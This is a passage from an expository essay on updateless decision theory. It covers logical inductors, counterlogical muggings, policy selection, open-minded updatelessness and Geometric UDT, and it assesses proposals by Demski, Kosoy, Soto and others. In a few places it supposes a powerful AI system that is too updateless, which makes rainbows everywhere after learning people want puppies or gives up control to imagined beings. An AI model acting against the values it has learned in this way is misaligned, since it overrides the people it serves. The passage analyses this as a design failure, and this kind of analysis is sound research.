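Garrabrant had hoped that *Universal Inductors* would provide one. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that receives no theorems and whose credences obey the probability axioms at every stage. It can still learn about a theory such as Peano arithmetic by conditionalizing on that theory's theorems. An agent could therefore keep the unconditional credences as its prior and use them to choose a policy that specifies an act for each set of theorems the agent might later prove.

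This fails because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in, but not about what computations will output. A short program can produce all the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a million digits and then differs takes a longer program, so the inductor gives such sequences much less weight. A sufficiently advanced universal inductor that has seen enough digits of pi will be nearly certain of a distant digit, even if nobody has told it that it is dealing with arithmetic. It can't treat the branch in which that digit is different as a serious possibility, so it can't be updateless about the calculation.

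*Doubts about Updatelessness* considers such an inductor in a counterlogical mugging. If the digit is even, the inductor is nearly certain that it is, so it expects a policy of paying to lose about $100 and refuses. If the digit is odd, the inductor is nearly certain that Omega will never ask for the money, so it expects a policy of paying to win about $10,000 at almost no cost and adopts it. If Omega bases its decision on this policy, the inductor gets the $10,000 when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even.

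Omega could object that if the digit had been different, the inductor's calculations would have come out differently too. But the inductor's traders use every efficient method of predicting the digits. Some use standard algorithms, some use algorithms nobody has invented yet, and some encrypt their work or check it for errors. To change one digit consistently, Omega would have to change everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics.

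Omega might alter only the calculations it can recognise. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega asks what two agents would have done if it had been even. The first agent's traders calculate pi in ways Omega does not recognise, so this agent still believes the digit is odd after Omega's changes. It therefore adopts the policy of paying and wins $10,000. Omega does change the second agent's calculations, so that agent believes the digit is even, refuses and gets nothing. The agents get different amounts because of how they do arithmetic. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair in the same way that it is unfair to reward agents for the language they are written in.

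It also suggests that an agent should learn whatever the predictor will hold fixed. Suppose Omega will pay Ann $2 if a bit is 1, provided that she would have paid $1 if it had been 0. Another bit, which she may look at first, matches this one 75 percent of the time. If she always pays, she gains 50 cents on average. If she looks, she can pay only when the other bit is 1, which is worth

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents

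So Ann should look, as long as Omega keeps the other bit the same when it works out what she would have done. If Omega changes that bit too, she should choose her policy before looking. By the same reasoning, she can use any mathematical fact that Omega would leave unchanged.

This is a strong objection to requiring every agent to care about impossible worlds, but a weaker one to the argument about writing a program. Ann does not know the digit when she writes her program, and she has reason to make it pay if Omega has a settled way of predicting what the program would do. She doesn't need to believe that Omega's method is the only correct one.

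### Relying on a logical counterfactual

The 2013 workshop notes propose a way to reason about both values of the digit. The agent gives some weight to Peano arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and some to Peano arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but if the digit is hard to calculate, only long proofs will show this. The agent picks a theory at random and samples valid proofs from it, favoring short ones. It looks for proofs of what its utility would be if it ran a particular program, and uses them to estimate which program is best. With suitable weights, it runs a program that pays Omega, but if someone offers it a direct bet on the digit, it runs a program that calculates the digit first. The designer still has to choose the theories and their weights.

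Demski considers a different approach in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. He assumes that Garrabrant's first obstacle has been solved by a trustworthy formal system that can prove how much utility the agent would have got by following another strategy. He uses this system as his logical counterfactual. It makes the choice between $5 and $10 easy, but it does not by itself give Ann a reason to pay Omega. If she finds that the digit is even and then supposes that she pays, the digit is still even and she is $100 poorer.

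Demski therefore places the problem in an endless series, in which Omega uses one digit of pi after another. If odd and even digits are equally common in the long run, always paying earns an average of $4,950 per problem, while refusing earns nothing. His agent has a finite list of strategies. In each round, it uses the logical counterfactual to calculate the average utility each strategy would have earned so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another has done better by more than a small margin.

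Demski proves that the agent's long-run average will be at least as high as the best strategy's, minus that margin, if two further conditions hold. First, each strategy's average must converge. Second, strategies that differ in only finitely many rounds must have the same long-run average, so that early mistakes eventually stop mattering. If one early decision affects every later round, the agent will ignore that effect when it chooses.

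Ann now compares real digits of pi and doesn't need to consider a world where one of them is different. But the result depends on which problems are in the series. If it contains only the even digits, always paying loses $100 each time, so the agent learns to refuse, although Omega's offer to Ann is the same. Demski compares choosing a series to choosing a prior. He suggests using the broader series when there is no reason to do otherwise, and doubts that anyone will find a universal one. He is also sceptical that the approach could work without the logical counterfactual or the finite list of strategies.

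### What an agent observes when it thinks

Another way to overcome the second obstacle is to give a logical inductor something like a prior over its own future thoughts. An agent that only thinks receives no observations from outside, and a list of the theorems it has proved would leave out much of what it has learned, such as a growing suspicion that a conjecture is true. Demski and colleagues therefore treat all the agent's credences together as its observation. A policy then assigns an act to every set of credences the agent might have.

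To compare policies, the agent needs a probability for each possible set of credences. But on any given day, a logical inductor has assigned credences to only finitely many sentences. If it has credences in a thousand sentences, a sentence stating all those credences has to describe all thousand, so it will be far longer than any of them. The inductor therefore has no credence in the descriptions of its own state that UDT needs.

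Sam Eisenstat's proposed solution, which he calls Bayesian logical induction, is unpublished, but Demski and colleagues describe it. It starts with a logical inductor whose credences obey the probability axioms. It then divides sentences into small ones, which the traders may already be trading, and large ones, which they are not. Changing the credences in large sentences does not affect whether the process meets the logical induction criterion, so Eisenstat can choose them to suit his purpose. He leaves the credences in small sentences as they were, apart from some rounding that keeps the number of possible lists of credences finite.

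He then requires that today's credence in a sentence φ, given that tomorrow's complete list of credences will be Q, equal the credence that Q gives to φ. The probabilities of the different lists must also fit today's credences:

Today's Cr(φ) = sum over lists Q of today's Cr(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q's credence in φ

Suppose the agent's credence in a conjecture is 0.5, and after another day's thought it will be either 0.8 or 0.4. The probability of reaching 0.8 must be 1/4 and that of reaching 0.4 must be 3/4, since 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the agent reaches 0.8, it has conditionalized on the sentence that describes its new list of credences. The day of calculation therefore counts as an observation, and an updateless agent could evaluate its policies using the credences it had before that day.

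However, an agent can meet these requirements and still be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. The equation holds, but the agent gives credence 0 to every change that thinking might bring, so it can't plan for any of them. Its credences in small sentences probably don't reflect this certainty. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's proposal needs further requirements to connect the two kinds of sentence.

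UDT also needs credences about what would follow from each response. The agent must evaluate sentences such as "if my credences were Q, I would take the $10", which are large because they contain Q. It might have learned from experience that taking the $10 is generally better, but nothing yet makes it apply this to a particular Q. Martín Soto proposed that if an agent believes something holds in every case, it should believe to the same extent that it holds in each particular case, even when the sentence about that case is large. Demski and colleagues suggest adding rules for expected values, such as requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values.

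In 2023, Soto and Demski added enough conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT for agents with computational uncertainty. Demski and colleagues say this version was "not a very good one" and did not lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that Eisenstat's construction, together with some form of the additional rules, would allow a better version and a more realistic theorem. They want the agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations except where its prior gives it a good reason not to. This could limit the harm done by bad early credences, but they have not shown how to guarantee this behavior. In *Coherent Care*, Demski writes that he has many ideas for his next tiling theorem but has struggled to narrow them down to an achievable next step.

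### Updating on mathematics but not on observations

In the comment where she compares updatelessness to traps, Kosoy says that an agent should keep to its prior about physics but learn freely about logic, which would avoid most of these difficulties. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin landed tails, but would refuse after calculating that a digit of pi was even.

Kosoy expresses the idea as a no-regret condition in a framework she calls Formal Computational Realism. In learning theory, regret usually means how much worse a learner does than some standard of comparison, and a no-regret condition requires average regret to shrink to zero over time. Kosoy believes her condition implies something like what Demski wants, which is that the agent can eventually learn, but she leaves the proof to future work. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes agents whose hypotheses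 cover both computations and physical states, and gives a mathematical method for working out which computations the physical world runs. Such an agent can at least represent computations and physical states separately.

A reader of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* defends the same division. He argues that an agent that learned freely from its own calculations would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it would be less likely to rush into a commitment that leads to a crash. He says it would still cooperate in the kinds of prediction problem that are common in real life. It would do badly if many people offered it counterlogical muggings, but he sees no reason to expect that, and he thinks the agent could commit itself in advance where necessary, for example by building another agent.

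Soto replies that no sharp line separates mathematical from empirical information, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that statements true by meaning alone can be cleanly separated from statements about the world. Mixed cases are easy to construct. Suppose a letter is locked in a safe, and the combination is the answer to a hard sum. Ann has access to the safe, so she only has to work out the sum to learn an empirical fact, namely what the letter says.

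The reader answers that a designer can still draw the line by treating what comes through the agent's sensors as observation and what the agent works out internally as calculation. Someone else in the discussion points out that a mathematical question has only one correct answer from the start, whereas several answers to an empirical question may be consistent, and unlimited computing power would not show which is true.

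These replies show that the distinction is usable, but drawing the line at the sensors has odd results. Ann refuses to pay Omega if she works out the digit of pi in her head, but pays if she reads it on a pocket calculator, because the reading counts as an observation and she sets it aside. Before she knows the digit, she expects to gain $4,950 more by using the calculator. So an agent that foresees a counterlogical mugging does have a reason to avoid a particular calculation, unless it can commit itself in some other way.

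Soto's other objection concerns commitment races. Exact copies of Omega's game may be rare, but he expects similar situations when agents bargain. An agent that always responds to its latest calculations may have to give way to agents that commit early. The reader replies that this example seems to count against being updateless about logic, since the early commitments cause the trouble.

Agents that commit early may do terrible damage, but an agent that keeps thinking cannot prevent this just by being more sensible. Kosoy's division still has an important practical advantage over the alternatives, because an agent that updates on its calculations doesn't need credences about impossible branches. Updatelessness about mathematics requires such credences, and existing proposals either leave someone to choose them or do not yet fully define them. But an agent that updates on its calculations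 is not self-endorsing in every case, because if it treats unknown digits like coin tosses, it will sometimes prefer to build a successor that pays.

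## Proposals for combining learning with updatelessness

Kosoy's agent updates on mathematics but keeps its original prior about everything else. In other proposals, what the agent updates on depends on how long ago it learned something, or on whether a possibility had ever occurred to it. These proposals aim to let some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence, an aim Demski states on a reference page called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*. The mugging that Omega repeats every week for the same coin toss is a good test of them, because a UDT agent pays forever and an updating agent never pays.

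### Choosing policies at an earlier stage of reasoning

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski describes an agent that reasons in two stages. On day n, it first runs a logical inductor only to an earlier day f(n), such as log n, and uses the resulting credences to choose a policy. Then it runs the inductor to day n and gives the results to the policy, which returns an act.

Chosen policy = the policy p with the highest E_f(n)(utility | the agent follows p)

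Here E_f(n) is an expectation calculated from the prices on day f(n). The agent uses these early credences to choose a policy for using its later ones, and nothing it works out later that day can change that policy. But f(n) grows with n, so the credences used to choose policies also improve, though much more slowly.

Suppose Omega bases its request every week on the same distant digit of pi, which is even, and Ann can spend log₂ n hours choosing her policy in week n. If the digit takes ten hours to calculate, she can't use it to choose her policy until week 1,024. She pays every week until then, a little over $100,000 in total, and then stops. If the digit takes twenty hours, she pays for about a million weeks. The same would happen with a tossed coin if reports of what she had seen reached the first stage with a similar delay.

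The delay also helps against a predictor with less computing time than the agent. Suppose the agent can calculate exactly what the predictor has put in the opaque box. If the agent bases its choice on the result, it will take both boxes, and even a weak predictor can foresee this. But if the first stage is short enough for the predictor to copy, the best policy at that stage is to take one box.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because its success depends on choosing f well. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays the mugger in more counterfactual muggings but takes longer to learn sensible policies. He says that reasoning with different amounts of computation gives different views of the same problem, none of which stands out as correct.

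Several readers tried to remove this choice. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that an inductor's initial credences are not good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early run. Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against acting on harmful information, but the earliest stage also makes sillier decisions, so someone still has to decide how fast f should grow. Demski would rather find out what people want to be updateless about. An AI system may give up control to beings that people don't think exist if it is too updateless, or miss chances to cooperate if it is too ready to update.

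There is also a problem that no choice of f solves. A troll guards a bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses only as an experiment, to find out what happens. Staying put is worth 5, crossing deliberately is worth 10, and crossing as an experiment is worth 0. Demski sketches an argument that the agent will learn not to cross:

1. Suppose the agent can prove, at its first stage, that crossing leads to 0.
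2. Then it will not choose a policy of crossing on its merits, so if it does cross, it is experimenting.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to 0.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to 0, crossing leads to 0. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to 0.

It therefore settles for 5. A slower f only delays this, because the first stage will eventually be long enough to find the proof. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the inductor's money wanted to cross. Demski expected the proof to bankrupt that trader but agreed that the argument needed more checking.

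*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also considers an agent that chooses a single policy for a whole series of decisions. Such a policy would probably gain nothing by replacing itself with another that runs equally fast, since it could use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do and do the same. But the agent would be stuck with its first choice. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still endorse itself, and he thought this method was unlikely to produce one.

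### Revising the prior when a new possibility comes to mind

A prior can also fail because it leaves out a possibility. Awareness growth is coming to conceive of a possibility one had given no credence, as when a player discovers an important rule halfway through a board game. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish two ways for an updateless agent to respond. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, though this may be impossible, since the new rule may forbid the planned move. An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy under the revised prior among those consistent with its past actions.

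Their example is a game of chicken in which Ben predicts Ann perfectly and moves first. Ann sees his move before she makes her own. She gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she swerves after he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal Ben goes straight only if he predicts that she will then swerve. A "crazy" Ben goes straight whatever he predicts. If c is Ann's prior credence that Ben is crazy, then

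Value of always going straight = (1 − c) × 0 − c × 10 = −10c

Value of swerving if Ben goes straight = −1

| Credence that Ben is crazy | Always go straight | Swerve if Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 |

Suppose it has never occurred to Ann that a driver might be crazy. She plans always to go straight and is certain that Ben will swerve. When he goes straight instead, she thinks of crazy drivers for the first time. If she is closed-minded, she drives on and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what credence she should have given to crazy drivers before the game, and she swerves if her answer is 0.5.

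This differs from updating. An updating agent who saw Ben coming would swerve whatever her prior, since swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. But if open-minded Ann decides that her original credence should have been 0.05, she goes straight and crashes, because under that prior never swerving was the better policy.

A normal Ben can exploit Ann's open-mindedness. If he foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he will go straight, and she will get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that returns to the old policy whenever revising it would allow such exploitation. Under this version, Ann would always go straight even with a revised credence of 0.5, though she now values that policy at −5. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always avoid both being exploited and following policies that are worse by its revised prior,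 and they think being exploited is the less serious problem.

Critics reply that this restarts the commitment race. If agents revise their priors when someone surprises them, each has a reason to do something outrageous first and let the others adjust. Defenders answer that Ann would be no better off if she had been aware of crazy drivers from the start, because she would have planned to swerve and a normal Ben would have gone straight. They say others can gain only by telling her about possibilities she would have wanted to consider anyway. This is a good answer if her revised prior is sound, but Ben can choose which possibilities to bring to her attention, and he has no reason to mention any that would make her stand firm.

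Awareness growth is different from learning by thought. When it first occurs to Ann that she might be living in a computer simulation, she becomes aware of a new possibility. If she later follows an argument that this is likely, she changes her credence in a possibility she already had in mind. Learning Newton's physics usually involves both, because few people think of the exact law that force equals mass times acceleration until someone tells them. Sometimes a new idea makes no practical difference. A forecaster who uses historical records to estimate the chance that a government will fall may never have thought of natural disasters, but the records already include governments that fell after one.

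By this standard, calculating a digit of pi is not awareness growth, because Ann can conceive beforehand of the digit being odd or even. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an agent should update on such results. Awareness growth can be hard to separate from learning a result when someone first thinks of a mathematical claim while reading its proof. To be open-minded but updateless about the claim, she would have to work out what credence she should have given it without the proof.

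Ann knew from the start that Omega's coin could land either way, so awareness growth gives her no reason to stop paying in the repeated mugging. But if she later thought of a new possibility, that No-mega might reward people for refusing, and decided that her prior credence in meeting him should have been 0.4, she would refuse Omega from then on. One of the three people who proposed open-minded updatelessness adds, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that an agent may also revise its prior by reflecting on how to set priors. Ann could then lower her credence in Lizard World, even though she had already thought of it, if she found a principle that gave it less weight.

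### How little the old prior settles

Open-minded updatelessness therefore needs a theory of how credences should change when awareness grows. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) distinguishes refinements, which divide a familiar possibility into finer ones, from expansions, which add a possibility outside all the old ones.

A popular proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, is that when a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratio between her credences in any two old ones should stay the same. Pettigrew gives a counterexample. Suppose Ann knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives a credence of 1/3 to each of liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, classical and ordoliberal. She may reasonably give each of the four positions a credence of 1/4, as she would have if she had known about them all along.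 Her credence that Jan is a liberal is now twice her credence that Jan is a conservative, though the two were equal before.

Pettigrew then asks what the standard arguments for conditionalization imply about awareness growth, and finds that they no longer agree.

- To rank plans for responding to new ideas as Greaves and Wallace rank plans for responding to evidence, Ann would need credences about which ideas she will have, but she cannot have a credence in an idea that has not occurred to her. So their argument allows any response.
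- Arguments about bets that are sure to lose money require her old credence to be an average of the new ones that her plan might lead to. This hardly limits what she does. If her credence goes from 0.5 to 0.9, some other idea might have taken it to 0.1.
- A later argument of Gallow's uses the old prior to assess the new credences directly. For refinements, it requires Ann to keep all her old credences, which would forbid the reasonable change about Jan. For expansions, it requires nothing, because the old possibilities no longer cover every case.

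An expansion can show that old credences need to change without showing what they should become. Suppose Ann gives a credence of 1/3 to each of the three original positions, liberal, centrist and conservative, and then realises that Jan might be a leftist. By her old credences, £1 is a fair price for a bet on any one of the three positions that pays £3 if Jan holds it. If she buys all three bets, she breaks even unless Jan is a leftist, in which case she loses £3. She has reason to give some credence to Jan being a leftist, but the bets do not determine how much.

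Pettigrew concludes that a prior constrains a person only while she still sees the world through it, and that she often stops doing so when her awareness grows. The effect is usually local, so learning about leftists may change Ann's credences about Jan but not about how many white rhinos are left. He says a prior tends to lose its authority when people realise they would have started with different credences if they had known about the new possibility. Macé and colleagues ask something similar of an open-minded agent.

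The possibility that Ben is a crazy driver is an expansion, since Ann was certain that he was normal. These arguments don't determine whether her original credence in that possibility should have been 0.05, in which case she crashes, or 0.5, in which case she swerves. This does not refute Macé and colleagues, because they take a theory of priors as given. But their proposal only specifies when an open-minded agent should reconsider, so the agent needs another source for the new credence.

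### Updating late, or limiting the links between branches

The repeated mugging and Lizard World are problems about possibilities the agent had in mind all along. For these problems, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* states two conditions an agent might meet. P₀ is the agent's original prior, and Pₙ is the set of credences it would have if it conditionalized on everything it had observed by time n.

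- Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility by Pₙ.
- Eventual Learning: at each time t, the agent follows UDT with Pₖ as its prior, where k may lag behind t but grows without limit.

Suppose Ann meets the second condition by always using her credences from a year ago as her prior. In the repeated mugging, she pays for 52 weeks, $5,200 in total. Her prior then includes the result of the toss, and she stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, she never stops paying, because her year-old credences never include the result of the latest toss. Once she has been on Earth for a year, she also stops caring about rewards in Lizard World.

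An agent that always uses its latest credences also meets the condition for Eventual Learning, but it never pays Omega. Demski has in mind an agent that is slower to adopt new credences and learns to pay when it faces many muggings with separate coins. He does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

Learning-UDT is harder to satisfy because the agent must eventually agree with its original prior as well as with every later stage. In the repeated mugging, paying is always better under P₀, but once Ann has seen the toss, refusing is always better under Pₙ, so no decision can satisfy both. An agent can therefore meet this condition only if such disagreements eventually stop, which means its actions in one branch cannot keep affecting its rewards in another forever.

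A designer can make an updateless agent learn either by changing the decision rule so that the agent eventually updates on each fact, or by keeping UDT and choosing a prior that limits the links between branches. Suppose Ann follows UDT, but her prior rules out any payment from Omega for requests after the 52nd week. She pays for 52 weeks and then refuses, just like the agent with a one-year delay.

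Before the toss, the two agents judge this policy differently. Suppose Omega will ask for 104 weeks and keep its promise. If the agent with the delay knows this, it expects to miss 52 payments worth $4,950 each, or $257,400 in total, and would like to remove the delay. The agent with the limited prior sees nothing to gain by changing, but only because it is wrong about Omega. An agent can therefore endorse itself because its limited prior keeps it from seeing what its policy costs.

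Demski leaves open whether an agent could have a prior rich enough to learn about unfamiliar decision problems, including muggings, while avoiding permanent links. With such a prior, UDT would learn without any change to its decision rule. He thinks another researcher has made at least some progress on this.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski also suggests treating the possibilities in the prior as parties to a negotiation. In a toy case in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega makes five requests based on a single coin toss, and Ann has $500. For each request she would agree to if the coin landed tails, she gains $10,000 if it lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails.

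| Times she agrees | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

UDT maximizes average wealth, so it agrees all five times. The product of the two amounts is highest when Ann agrees twice. Using the product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get with no agreement. The table assumes that each branch would get nothing if the negotiation failed.

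In *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025), the fallback is the policy that an updating agent would follow. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and chooses the policy π that maximizes

product over hypotheses H of [EU(π | H) − EU(fallback | H)]

where EU(π | H) is the expected utility of π if H is true. No policy may leave any hypothesis with less than the fallback. Without that restriction, as a reader pointed out, two large losses would multiply to give a large positive number. The division into hypotheses and the fallback stay fixed, while the weight that each hypothesis receives depends on the bargain.

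Demski's main example is a powerful AI system that has to learn what people value. Its designers know only that people value either rainbows or puppies, and they consider both equally likely. The system can find out which within seconds. Filling the world with the right thing is worth 100 for rainbows or 90 for puppies, and filling it with the wrong thing is worth nothing. Making whichever one people value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50 and always making puppies is worth 45. UDT therefore responds to the evidence as an updating system would.

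But people may also care about what the system would do in the other possible world. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". He argues that they are hard to exclude, because someone might run a detailed simulation of the other world, or care about patterns that exist only in mathematics.

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
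| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows everywhere, even after the system has learned that people want puppies. Geometric UDT cannot do this, because the value under the puppy hypothesis would fall below its fallback of 90. No policy improves on the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the system can do no better than the fallback, which is to make what people value.

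A policy that cannot be improved under one hypothesis without doing worse under another maximizes expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and the designers' prior the "honest" one. Here the honest prior gives rainbows a weight of 1/2. The fair prior gives them 9/19 (about 0.47), and under it every policy in the table has the same value.

Geometric UDT's behavior in the repeated mugging depends on how the agent divides its prior. If a single hypothesis covers both sides of the coin, paying gains an average of $4,950 a week under that hypothesis, and Ann pays forever. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying makes the outcome under tails worse than the fallback, so she never pays. Demski had already noted in his 2024 essay that the winning branch can't compensate the losing one, and he imagined the mugging as part of some larger bargain. The symmetric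 mugging, in which Omega makes the same offer whichever way the coin lands, is a bargain of this kind, so Geometric UDT pays.

Demski says his proposal addresses the problems raised in the earlier essay, but it only partly addresses Lizard World. If the lizards rewarded Ann for giving away all her money on Earth, doing so would make the outcome under the Earth hypothesis worse than its fallback, so she would ignore them. But the lizards in his example reward updating. They pay the full reward under the fallback and withhold it if she pays Omega. So if Lizard World is a separate hypothesis, it can block her from paying Omega, however improbable it is and however small the reward. Ordinary UDT would ignore a small reward in such an unlikely world.

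One reader of *Geometric UDT* argued that if both hypotheses care equally about every world, making rainbows everywhere is right, because rainbows give more value. Demski agreed that this would follow if the even odds represented people's actual preferences. But he took them to represent uncertainty about an unknown truth, in which case making only rainbows might be an avoidable catastrophe. He later granted that the objection had some force, but maintained that people know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are.

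His figures do not support such a strong claim. If people value rainbows, making only rainbows is worth 200 and the bargain is worth 100. They can, however, know that the bargain is never worse than the fallback. That guarantee will appeal to designers who care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average, but the argument for making only rainbows under UDT was that it maximizes the average.

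Another reader asked whether one pair of directly opposed hypotheses would make the bargain fail, and Demski agreed that it would. If every gain for one is a loss for the other, neither can gain, so the product is always 0 and the method ranks an improvement for all the other hypotheses no higher than the fallback. With a very broad set of hypotheses, each might have an exact opposite. He suggested bargaining only among a large enough coalition of hypotheses, which designers would choose so that it very probably included people's real values.

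A third reader proposed giving the system different preferences, so that it tries to satisfy the values it finds in its own world and ignores the other world. This would remove the problem in the example, but it would also discard part of what people wanted if their values extended to other worlds.

### Which prior deserves trust

The objection that an agent which updates will want to become updateless also applies to these proposals, as the example of the one-year delay showed. The objection is weaker if Ann is open-minded, because she cannot plan around a possibility that has never occurred to her, and she may expect her later self to set a better prior. Macé and colleagues think that an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if staying open-minded takes more computation, if it might lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent does not now endorse, or if others treat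 closed-minded agents differently. The last condition is plausible in a game of chicken, where a simple fixed policy is easier to predict and so makes a more effective threat.

Demski answers this objection in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* by arguing that an agent may not know which prior it should be faithful to. He asks an imaginary opponent to suppose that people know exactly what they value and how to build a UDT agent, and only need to choose its prior. The opponent would choose people's own prior, because an agent with a broader one would make sacrifices for worlds that people don't believe in, and an agent whose prior contained too much information would miss trades that they would endorse.

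But nobody knows exactly what that prior is, so the opponent suggests that the system study people to estimate it. Demski then asks whether the system should be updateless about the answer. Suppose the designers have narrowed the choice to two priors, and only the system will be able to tell which is right. Suppose also that a UDT agent weighting them equally would cause a catastrophe, as judged by the right prior. The opponent concedes that the system should update on which prior is right. Demski answers that people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they would endorse.

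Demski also replies on practical grounds to the opponent's suggestion that later beliefs are just one more observation. To plan for them in advance, an agent would have to represent every set of beliefs it might come to hold, and each set may be as large as its present beliefs or larger. Updating may therefore take less computation than planning. He worries that this reply leaves UDT as the ideal that limited agents only approximate, whereas he thinks even the choice of a prior needs a standard beyond what the agent happens to believe.

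This is a good reason to let an agent revise a prior it has grounds to distrust, such as one that gives too much weight to the lizards, but a weaker reason to have it update on everything after a delay. Demski counts a coin as fair if he can see it as part of a series of tosses that come out about even and contain no pattern he could exploit. By that standard, Ann can know that Omega's coin landed tails and still think her prior was right to give heads a probability of one half. Doubts about her prior therefore give her no reason to stop paying after a year. If she does stop, she still has to explain why the toss is a reason to refuse then but not in the first week.
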